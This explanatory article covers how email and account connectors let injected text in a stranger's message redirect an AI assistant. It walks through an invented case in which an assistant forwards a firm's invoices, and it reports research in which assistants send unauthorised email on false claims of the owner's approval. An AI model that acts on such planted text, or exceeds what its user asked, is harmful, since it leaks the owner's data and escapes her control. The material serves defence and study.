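# Connector permissions for AI assistants that act on email and other accounts

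## How an assistant acts on a mailbox, and why a stranger's email can direct it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own. It needs a connector, which is a link that lets the assistant read or change data in an outside account such as Gmail, Outlook or Google Drive. Companies use different names for connectors. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps on ChatGPT* calls them "apps" and uses "plugin" for a package that can hold one or more apps.

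Once the owner of an account has set up a connector, she can ask the assistant to find a message, summarise a thread or send a reply. But anyone who knows her address can put text into her mailbox, and the model processes that text the same way it processes her requests. The assistant may therefore act on a stranger's message, which an ordinary email program would only display. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users.

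### One request, from the user to the mailbox and back

In an invented example, the owner of a small firm has connected her mailbox to an AI assistant. She asks it to summarise her unread mail and answer a supplier's question about a delivery date. One of the unread messages is from a stranger and contains a request to forward the firm's recent invoices to an outside address. The owner has not read this message, and she has not asked the assistant to forward anything.

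The assistant does its work through tool calls. A tool call is one structured request by the model to a connector, with an operation name and arguments, such as send_email(recipient, subject, body). OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out a loop of five steps. Applied to the owner's request, it runs like this:

1. The assistant's application sends the model her request, together with a list of the operations on offer: search the mailbox, read a message, send an email.
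2. The model responds with a tool call for the unread messages.
3. The application runs the call. Its code passes the request to the connector, which presents the owner's authorisation to the email provider, and the provider returns the messages.
4. The application sends the model a second request, which contains the original prompt, the tool definitions, the model's own tool call and the output of that call.
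5. The model writes its answer or responds with more tool calls, in this case a send_email call addressed to the supplier, and the loop goes round again.

The software that links an assistant to a mail provider can be quite simple. The Gmail example in OpenAI's *GPT Action Library* is a short schema that points to Google's servers and describes operations for reading, writing and sending mail. OpenAI states in its help page on the Google app that ChatGPT can reach only what the connected account can reach. Within that limit, the assistant acts with the owner's rights, subject to the OAuth scopes (named permissions that an account provider gives to an outside application) she has granted. The provider receives the same kind of request whether the idea of sending an email came from her or from someone else's message.

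The stranger's text enters at step 4. A tool's output usually goes back to the model as a plain string, so the bodies of the unread messages are now in the model's context, the text it uses to produce its next output. That context contains the owner's instruction, followed by the supplier's question and the request for invoices, and all of it is input to the model's next tool call. None of this required a break-in. The stranger sent an email, the provider delivered it, and the connector fetched what the application requested.

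An assistant can act on email while the mailbox's owner is away. OpenAI lets eligible users create tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives, although a task pauses if an action needs approval.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting the same for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by the centre's David C, explains that a model doesn't handle instructions and data separately. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens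 so far. The paper concludes that developers may never be able to separate the two completely.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the context in role tags, which label it as system instructions, user text, the model's own reasoning or tool output, and by training models to rank these roles. A model should treat tool output as information and never as commands. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation between instructions and data into a model's architecture, tests how well models maintain it with 9,160 pairs of instructions and input data. A model scores well if it carries out an unrelated instruction placed in the instructions but ignores the same instruction placed in the data.

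Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by its role tags. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Style determined whether a passage registered as reasoning, and the tags had little effect. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with a probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with the tags removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text.

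Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least of this confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may ignore a stranger's request. It may identify the email as outside content, in which case the wording would make no difference. Or the wording may resemble attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar wording may get through. They argue that present defences rely mostly on this resemblance.

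### Indirect prompt injection

This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content the assistant reads, such as an email, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. In a direct injection, the user types the attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and applications they had built. They listed email as one way to deliver the instructions, and foresaw messages that would make a personal assistant look up personal data and send it out, or that would spread from one mailbox to the next.

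AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), measures how well tool-using agents do ordinary tasks, including email tasks, when they encounter injected instructions that serve an attacker's goal.

Models have become much harder to divert. In July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published results on a newer benchmark of 1,130 attacks that it had built with the testing company Gray Swan, two government institutes and other developers. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic was comparing its own model with competitors', and it warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In its own browser tests, which used attacks by professional testers, at least one attempt got through in 11 of 129 scenarios when Opus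 5 used extended reasoning without added safeguards. No attempts got through when the company's strongest safeguards were on.

OpenAI's figures suggest that Sol is more vulnerable to attacks in outside content than to direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio between the rates deserves little weight.

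The best counter-evidence is a public challenge described in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address, fifteen lines of security instructions and a secret file, and invited strangers to extract the secret. About 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days, and none succeeded. By June, when Willison (2026) wrote about the test, there had been 6,000 attempts and no leak.

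That is an impressive record, but the conditions favoured the agent. Irarrázaval points out that most attackers sent one-off messages and did not build up a correspondence. Around the 500th email, the agent also recorded in its memory that the volume looked like a coordinated security exercise. In an ordinary inbox, a hostile message arrives among invoices and newsletters, with no such warning. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. That seems right for email, because an attacker can easily send another message and the owner cannot recall an invoice once it has been sent.

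### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

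The compiler used its own right to access that file on behalf of the customer, who had no such right. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the person running it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate rights leads it to misuse them.

The assistant in the invoice case is in the same position as the compiler. The stranger cannot open the firm's invoices, but the assistant can, and it can also send mail in the owner's name.

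Hardy proposed capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and no customer had one. This works because a compiler writes statistics and debugging output at separate places in its code, and a programmer can attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation, since it processes the owner's request and the stranger's in a single computation. For this reason, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting what it can do. He passes on a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that had read the stranger's email could not access the invoices. Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent the assistant from answering the supplier,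 who is an outsider too.

### The lethal trifecta

Whether a confused assistant can leak anything depends on what else it can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that an attacker can steal data when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", was warning people who combine tools from different suppliers, but a single email tool can provide all three capabilities. Most of the middle column below comes from PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, a security vendor's audit of common connectors.

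| Capability | What a mailbox connector supplies | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Financial records, contracts, credentials, legal correspondence | The recent invoices |
| Untrusted content | Messages, subject lines and attachments from any outside sender | The stranger's email |
| A way to communicate outward | Sending, forwarding, scheduling and drafting mail | A send_email call to the stranger's address |

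A single connector can both read and send email. The permissions in OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT* cover both, and they extend to supported shared mailboxes.

Removing an assistant's send operation does not fully prevent it from leaking data. PromptArmor points out that a search tool transmits its query to a third party, so an operation described as read-only can still carry data out. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches. An owner therefore has to consider everything the assistant can do, including through built-in browsing and every other connector she has switched on.

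The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. A stranger's email could also prompt the assistant to delete messages, which doesn't require a way to send data out. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious failure called judgment manipulation, in which outside text contains no instructions but still sways the model's conclusions. In the invoice case, the assistant might write a summary that presents the stranger as an important client.

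### Where the chain can break

For the invoices to leave, the assistant has to read the stranger's message, act on it, find the files and send them to an outside address. The owner, or the company that built the assistant, can interrupt this at several points:

- When she connects the account, she can grant permission to read mail and withhold permission to send it.
- When the message arrives, the application can give it to a model that has no tools, so that the part of the system exposed to the stranger has no power to act.
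- When the model proposes to forward the invoices, the application can demand a reason and compare it with what she asked for, which was a summary and one reply.
- Before the call runs, the application can show her the recipient and the attachments and ask her to allow or deny it.
- After she approves, the application can refuse to run anything that differs from what she saw.
- At the exit, a rule can block recipients she has never written to, or stop invoices from going to anyone outside a fixed list.

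None of these is complete by itself. Qu and colleagues checked eleven defence systems and found that none met all four of their requirements: each action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction, sensitive data goes only to authorised destinations, outside text does not distort the model's judgment, and tools do only what their makers declare. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and reports on trials of five commercial agents. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

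Each safeguard must also allow the reply to the supplier, which uses the same send_email operation as the theft and also goes to someone outside the firm.

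## What connecting an account permits

The assistant in the invoice case can send mail because the owner allowed it to when she connected her mailbox. Her permission sets the outer limit on what the assistant can do there. It is a standing grant, meaning it covers future actions until someone revokes it.

### From the consent screen to a stored token

OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* describes how to connect an account. The owner selects the app, or the plugin that contains it, and chooses which account to use. She signs in with the provider, so ChatGPT never receives her password. Google or Microsoft then shows a consent screen listing the services and scopes that ChatGPT has requested. If she approves, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that ChatGPT attaches to later requests as proof of her permission.

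An access token accompanies each request and expires quickly. A refresh token lasts longer and lets the application obtain new access tokens without asking her again. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says the company encrypts the refresh tokens it stores and discards access tokens almost immediately after use. It also keeps both out of the model's prompts, so an injected instruction has little chance of extracting them. But the stranger in the invoice case needs only a send_email call, because the application adds the token itself.

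The owner can revoke ChatGPT's access by disconnecting the account in ChatGPT, and the provider may also offer a way to unlink it. Disconnecting stops only future access. OpenAI warns that existing conversations, saved files and memories remain, so a summary of the owner's invoices, for example, stays in her chat history until she deletes it.

In an organisation, tokens can also outlast a change of policy. ad-cloud-sec's *Securing the Claude Enterprise M365 Connector*, a security practitioner's review from early 2026, reports that Claude's connector for Microsoft 365 requested offline_access, a scope that makes Microsoft issue refresh tokens. These tokens last up to 90 days, and regular use extends them. If an administrator later restricts the connector to a small pilot group, people who connected earlier keep valid tokens until someone revokes their sessions.

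### Gmail's scopes in the invoice case

Google publishes a list of Gmail scopes with a short description of each. The last column shows how they apply to the owner's request to summarise her unread mail and answer the supplier.

| Scope | Google's description | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | "View your email messages and settings" | The assistant can write the summary and find the invoices. It cannot answer the supplier or forward anything through Gmail. |
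| gmail.send | "Send email on your behalf" | The assistant can send a reply that the owner dictates. It cannot read the supplier's question, the stranger's message or the invoices. |
| gmail.compose | "Manage drafts and send emails" | As with gmail.send, and the assistant can also manage drafts. |
| gmail.modify | "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" | The assistant can do everything the owner asked, and everything the stranger asked. |
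| mail.google.com | "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email" | As with gmail.modify, and the assistant can also delete messages without passing them through the trash. |

An application could request only the gmail.readonly and gmail.send scopes, which would be enough to carry out the owner's request but also the theft. Google offers no scope for writing drafts without sending them, so an owner who wants to check and send every reply herself has to rely on the assistant's own settings to stop it from sending.

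Google classes gmail.send as "sensitive" and gmail.readonly as "restricted", the stricter class. The classes reflect how much user data an application can reach and determine how closely Google vets the developer. They don't rank the damage a misdirected assistant could do.

ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify permission, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). It also requests calendar.events, which lets it change calendar entries, but it can only read Google Contacts. Since 28 August, subscribers on supported plans have been able to use several Google accounts in one conversation. If someone connects both a personal and a work account, an email sent to the personal mailbox could direct an assistant that also has access to the work mailbox.

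### Microsoft's scopes and shared mailboxes

Because the assistant acts with the rights of whoever connects it, the same Microsoft 365 scope can expose very different amounts of mail.

The Mail.Read scope covers the user's own mailbox. Mail.Read.Shared extends this to every shared or delegated mailbox the user can open. If a firm's bookkeeper connects her account and also has access to a shared mailbox for invoices, the assistant can open the shared mailbox only with Mail.Read.Shared. For an executive assistant's account, Mail.Read.Shared might include the inboxes of the company's directors. ad-cloud-sec considers it the scope most likely to get through a review without scrutiny, and notes that an administrator can revoke it without affecting access to the user's own mail.

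In ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, the same reviewer reports that a global administrator who grants Mail.Read still can't read a colleague's mailbox through the connector, because Exchange gives administrators no automatic access to mail content. In SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, however, an administrator's role can give the connector access to files across the whole organisation. Anthropic responded that such accounts already have this access and the connector merely reflects it. The reviewer accepts that the connector works as designed, but argues that it reduces a deliberate administrative procedure to a single typed request. This would also make access easier for an attacker who injects an instruction.

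Both reviews describe the connector when it could only read. If a scope for sending were added, a hostile message in any of these mailboxes could cause the assistant to email data directly to an attacker.

### Six layers of control in ChatGPT

A company that manages a shared ChatGPT workspace has controls beyond the provider's consent screen. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* distinguishes six, and OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes how they interact.

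| Layer | What it decides | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin installation | Whether a plugin is available to members | Give access to an outside account, or to an app that an administrator has blocked |
| Workspace app settings | Whether anyone in the workspace can use the app | Distinguish between members |
| Role controls (Enterprise and Edu plans) | Which members can use the app | Limit what the app does for those members |
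| Provider authorization | Which account ChatGPT can reach, and with which scopes | Enable an action that the workspace has disabled |
| Action controls | Which operations the app offers, such as reading or sending | Withdraw the provider's consent |
| App permissions | When ChatGPT asks before it uses an available operation | Add or revoke access |

An owner who suspects a problem has to disconnect the account to end ChatGPT's access. Changing her app permission to "Always ask" would make ChatGPT check with her more often, but it would not change the access Google granted.

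Action controls are more useful against the theft. If an administrator disables sending, the assistant can't forward the invoices even though the Google scope allows it. If the app offers drafting as its own action, the administrator can still allow drafting, a separation that Gmail's scopes lack. Only OpenAI's software enforces the restriction, and Google would still accept a request to send. Disabling sending also blocks the reply to the supplier. Some apps have no configurable action controls.

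Administrators can leave gaps in an app's permissions without noticing. The "Disable new actions" setting blocks only actions that OpenAI adds later and leaves existing ones on. When an administrator selects both read and write actions for an app, OpenAI also enables future actions by default, so the app can gain abilities that nobody in the company has reviewed. Some workspaces also keep a synced index of company files, and limits on direct actions may not restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from that index.

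### Declining part of the request

Google's consent screen lets the owner approve only some of the requested permissions, but ChatGPT requires all of them. If she leaves any out, ChatGPT displays a message saying so, and OpenAI instructs her to try again and choose "Select all". She can connect fewer Google apps, for example Gmail without Calendar, but she must approve every permission for the ones she connects.

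OpenAI chose to request the gmail.modify scope for ChatGPT's Gmail connection, which covers both reading and sending email. Users connecting Gmail therefore can't let ChatGPT read their email without also giving it permission to send. OAuth would allow them to grant only read access, since Google has a read-only scope.

Organisations have somewhat more choice. OpenAI states that in managed workspaces ChatGPT requests the Google scopes needed for the actions administrators have enabled. If a company doesn't approve a scope, its users will run into errors unless it disables every action that depends on that scope. For Microsoft accounts, a ChatGPT administrator can leave individual permissions out of the request before sending it to Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Entra's confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the Microsoft administrator must accept the whole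 request or cancel it.

### What a scope leaves out

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) distinguishes between an operator, which is an action such as sending an email, and its operands, which are details such as the recipient and attachments. A user's task implies particular combinations of the two, but even a well-chosen OAuth scope covers only the operator.

The reply to the supplier and the forwarded invoices differ in recipient, content and whose idea it was to send them, but the gmail.modify scope can't record any of these differences. The scope also doesn't expire when the assistant finishes the task. A narrower scope can still prevent many kinds of damage, but if it permits an operation the user needs for one purpose, it also permits other uses of that operation.

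*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAUTH, which authorises only the specific operations that a task implies. In tests on AgentDojo and a separate deployment of the OpenClaw agent, PAUTH allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call, but the tests covered only known scenarios. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that carries structured authorisation details. A provider could use these details to limit a grant to particular recipients or files, but Gmail's published scopes contain no such field.

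### MiniScope: finding the smallest sufficient set

A less drastic approach keeps the provider's existing scopes and requests as few of them as possible. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope*, a system that sits between the agent and the user's accounts. It holds the credentials and starts with no permissions. For each request, the agent submits its planned calls. MiniScope calculates which scopes they need, asks the user to approve any she hasn't already granted, and then checks every call against her approvals. Permissions lapse at the end of the session unless she selects "Always allow".

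To compare scopes, MiniScope uses the provider's documentation to list the methods, or individual operations, that each one authorises. If everything scope A allows is also allowed by scope B, then A sits below B in a hierarchy. Choosing the scopes then becomes an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each scope *v* gets a variable *x(v)*, which is 1 if MiniScope selects that scope and 0 if it doesn't:

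- Minimise the sum of *cost(v)* × *x(v)* over all scopes.
- For every call in the plan, select at least one scope that covers it, either directly or through a narrower scope beneath it.

MiniScope scores each scope by the number of methods it authorises. Scopes that the user has already granted stay fixed at 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gmail.readonly authorises 30 methods, gmail.send authorises 2 and gmail.modify authorises 50. A plan to read mail and send a reply could use the first two, for a total of 32, or gmail.modify alone, for a total of 50, so MiniScope would choose the first two.

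Choosing the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the best combined set, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods can be authorised in more than one way. Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. Proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the same scopes as MiniScope 70–83% of the time, and open models did so 20–34% of the time. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time.

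The researchers then compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their advertised functions needed, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods but needed only 32. Its permissions included changing and deleting mail, although the interface described it as read-only. Claude's Gmail connector requested exactly the 32 it needed. These figures date from late 2025. OpenAI now lists sending email among the actions an app can take, so some of the extra permissions now have a use, but they are still unnecessary for an owner who only wants a summary.

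MiniScope can stop an injected instruction that needs a permission the user hasn't granted. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting requires a new permission, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. The invoice case would produce no such warning, because the owner already approved sending when she asked for a reply, and forwarding the invoices needs no further permission. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the granted permissions, including those that make the same call with different arguments.

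The number of methods a scope authorises is also only a rough measure of privilege. Google Calendar's scope for reading all events authorises fewer methods than its scope for reading only public events, so MiniScope's hierarchy ranks the first as narrower even though it exposes more private data. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their smallest set is unique. Two sets could tie for smallest but permit different things, and someone would still have to choose between them.

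### Asking for scopes as tasks need them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. Its current authorization rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July and include a procedure called step-up authorization. An assistant can begin with a few scopes and request others when a task calls for them. If the owner's mail connector used it, the sequence would be:

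1. The assistant connects without a token. The connector's server refuses the request and names the scope it needs, in this case permission to read mail.
2. The owner approves reading, and the assistant summarises her messages.
3. The assistant tries to answer the supplier. The server returns an "insufficient_scope" error that names the permission to send.
4. The assistant combines the new scope with those it requested before, and the owner sees a second consent request.
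5. If she approves, the assistant receives a new token and tries the reply again.

An owner who only asks for summaries would never grant permission to send. A stranger's request to forward her invoices would then trigger a consent screen she had no reason to expect. In the invoice case, though, she expects a consent screen because she asked for a reply.

The procedure has no matching step for giving scopes back. Because Step 4 keeps earlier permissions so that the assistant doesn't lose access it needs for other work, a connection used for many tasks tends to accumulate them. Much also depends on the software at each end, since authorization is optional in MCP and most of the rules on choosing scopes are recommendations. If a server doesn't specify the scopes it needs, the assistant should request everything on the server's published list, which is meant to be a minimal set under the specification.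 In February, before the current version, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the tool offered no way to approve an extra scope, so the user had to log out and start again.

MCP requires each token to name the server it is for, and servers must reject tokens meant for others, so a token for a calendar connector won't work at a mail connector. Within one connector, the developer decides how broad the scopes are. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes MCP's scopes as coarse-grained.

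*MCP* (2026), an article by WorkOS, which sells identity software, describes an agent that calls an operation to delete a production database. The call goes ahead because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier. MCP has no standard way for the server to require confirmation that the user is still there. Likewise, if the mailbox owner approves sending in the morning, that approval covers an email the assistant sends in the afternoon, whoever prompted it.

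## How outside content starts or redirects an action

In the invoice case, the owner starts the run and the stranger's email redirects it. With other settings, the email could start the run by itself. Both are examples of indirect triggering, in which content from someone other than the user starts or redirects an assistant's action. The main triggers differ in who starts the run, what the user can see, and how early a safeguard can take effect.

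| Trigger | Who starts the run | What the user sees | Earliest point for a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content met during an ordinary request | The user, who is usually present | Her request, the answer and any approval prompts | When the content reaches the model |
| A message that starts a task | The sender, often while the user is away | Usually nothing until the run finishes or pauses | Before the run, through a condition on the sender or subject |
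| An invitation, notification or shared file | Usually the user, by asking about her day or her files | An ordinary calendar entry, notification or document | When the outsider adds the item, if the service limits who can |
| Content stored in memory | The user, in a later session | A normal conversation, with no sign of the original message | When the assistant saves the memory |

### Hostile content met during an ordinary request

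An account owner asks for a summary, and the connector fetches a stranger's email along with her other messages. In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks that relied on such requests, ShadowLeak on ChatGPT and EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Unless the application displays its tool calls or asks for approval, the owner sees nothing between her request and the answer.

An assistant may process a hostile email while the user is away from the screen. On paid plans, ChatGPT can repeat a task as often as once an hour, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. An hourly inbox summary processes the same hostile email as one the user requests in person.

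### Messages that start a task

ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks respond to new Gmail messages, Slack channel messages or activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. To create one, the owner connects her account, describes the event and the action she wants, and reviews the task's trigger, condition and prompt. After that, other people's messages or GitHub activity can start the assistant.

The first safeguard is the condition that starts the task. A Gmail task can filter by sender or subject. If the owner limits the task to her supplier's address, a stranger's email shouldn't start it, but an email from an attacker who took over the supplier's account would. A subject filter is weaker because the sender writes the subject line.

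A task pauses when an action needs approval, but OpenAI says only that sending a message or changing outside data "may require approval". If the owner's settings allow sending without approval, she might learn about the forwarded invoices only from the record of the finished run. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* tells users to review every run in the Scheduled tab, but by then the invoices would already have been sent. She can pause or delete the task to stop it from processing new mail, and OpenAI says that disconnecting Gmail also ends the monitoring.

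In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, a journalist describes letting ChatGPT watch the whole inbox but interrupt only when a message created a real obligation. In a task like this, the model processes the sender's text before deciding whether to alert the user. It would not alert the user to a hostile message that seemed routine.

Users can also share tasks by link. The recipient's copy runs someone else's instructions with the recipient's account permissions, so she needs to read the full prompt before scheduling the task.

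### Invitations, notifications and shared files

Email filters don't stop text that arrives by another route, such as a calendar invitation. The meeting's organiser writes the invitation's title and description, and both can end up in the guest's calendar. OpenAI suggests connecting Gmail and Google Calendar so that ChatGPT can prepare briefs from calendar events and related emails. An assistant doing this would process the organiser's text along with the guest's private emails.

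Phone notifications carry text from many apps. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that attackers could take over Gemini, Google's assistant, through notifications on Android phones. Google has several layers of defence against injected instructions. Still, an assistant with no mailbox permissions could process messages from strangers through notifications.

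Shared files work in a similar way. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's Library can show files and folders that other people have shared directly with the connected Google account. If the user sees a document with a plausible name and asks about it, the assistant processes its contents. An organisation can reduce the exposure by limiting which outsiders may share files with its staff.

An attacker in a group chat may be a legitimate member. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on real agent applications, includes a case in which an administrator gives an agent confidential client information in a private conversation. An ordinary member of a shared group then tries to make the agent post that information in the group.

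### Content stored in memory

Some assistants save facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. If an outside message influences what the assistant saves, the message can affect an action days later, after it has left the model's context. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT used memory this way.

OpenAI says that eligible information from connected Google apps may help personalise ChatGPT when Memory is on, and that some sources or workflows prevent it from saving new memories. Blocking a memory before it is stored is the best time to intervene. If an email does plant a false memory, the user can delete it later, but only if she reviews her saved memories and recognises that it is false. An approval prompt could still stop an action that results from the memory, although there would be no suspicious email for the prompt to show.

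### Commands and false context

A hostile message can command the assistant to take an action, such as forwarding invoices. It can also omit the command and make the action look appropriate, for example by claiming that the account owner has already agreed to it. Defences that scan for commands may miss messages without one.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a test using 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed by only one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. In the other, it was neutral, though it sometimes said that an automated reply would be welcome.

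The researchers ran two Meta classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral email. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59.

Another test measured how often an assistant would send an email when its user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, sent one in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% with the neutral clause. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim added only three or four percentage points, so most of the failures came from the models ignoring the limits of the user's request, even without deception.

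A model trained to disregard outside instructions, as SecAlign was, may also fail to warn its user about them. On 4,300 injected emails written by people in a public challenge, neither Llama nor SecAlign sent anything. But when the researchers asked the models to summarize the emails and flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

### The argument that agents may always fall

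Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training cannot remove the problem of false context. Their argument has five steps:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context. They take this from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass.
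2. An attacker can make a false claim about one of these that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. An assistant can verify some claims but not others.
4. There can therefore be two situations that look identical to the assistant, one in which the action is appropriate and one in which it is an attack.
5. The assistant can respond only to what it observes, so it acts with the same probability, *p*, in both.

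The assistant makes an error with probability *p* in the attack and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* in the legitimate situation. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

Suppose a stranger emails to ask for the recent invoices and says that the owner agreed to this by phone. Sending them is right if she did, but it is theft if the stranger made up the call. An assistant that cannot tell which is true and sends the invoices 10% of the time falls for 10% of the attacks and refuses 90% of the honest requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that an attacker can argue from consequences, for instance by warning that the firm will lose a client if nobody replies. The assistant may know who is asking for what and still be unable to tell whether the warning is true.

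The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on step 4. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that two such situations exist in every deployment. They also say a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. For the phone call, the owner is that verifier, since she knows whether she agreed. The ambiguity is hardest to resolve when she is away and the assistant may act without her.

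The result also treats both errors as equally bad, which an owner has no reason to do. A rule against sending invoices solely because an email requests them sets *p* to zero, so this attack always fails. The owner must then confirm honest requests herself. That is a small burden compared with losing the invoices, but applying the same rule to every routine reply would make the assistant nearly useless. The argument is therefore much stronger against an assistant that handles all correspondence alone than against one that must check a few dangerous actions with its owner.

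### The email-assistant experiment

To show that the problem is practical, the researchers attacked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They drew 150 scenarios from their dataset, each with a user request that did not authorise sending an email. A second copy of the model was shown the assistant's system prompt and wrote the hostile emails. After each failure, it received feedback from a judge and tried again. For each scenario, it could write three separate series of up to 15 emails. An attack succeeded if the assistant called send_email.

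The tailored attacks worked in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails from the dataset. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Most successful attacks attributed a false statement to the user, and the assistant treated it as her instruction. When the researchers sent the best emails unchanged to other models, the emails succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

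Emails meant to rely only on persuasion, without invented approvals, succeeded less often. They rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0%, but the attacking model often broke its rules and invented an agreement, so this figure is weak evidence of how well persuasion works alone.

The 96.7% success rate may overstate the risk to a mailbox owner for two reasons. First, the assistant was instructed to send any email it judged appropriate and forbidden to write a draft or ask the user first, so it couldn't check a claimed approval in the most obvious way. Second, an attack counted as a success if the assistant sent any unauthorised email, often a routine confirmation. An assistant that wrongly confirms a meeting might still refuse to forward a year of invoices. Even so, the experiment shows that an assistant that rarely fails on fixed emails can still fail almost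 every time against an attacker who writes emails for that particular assistant.

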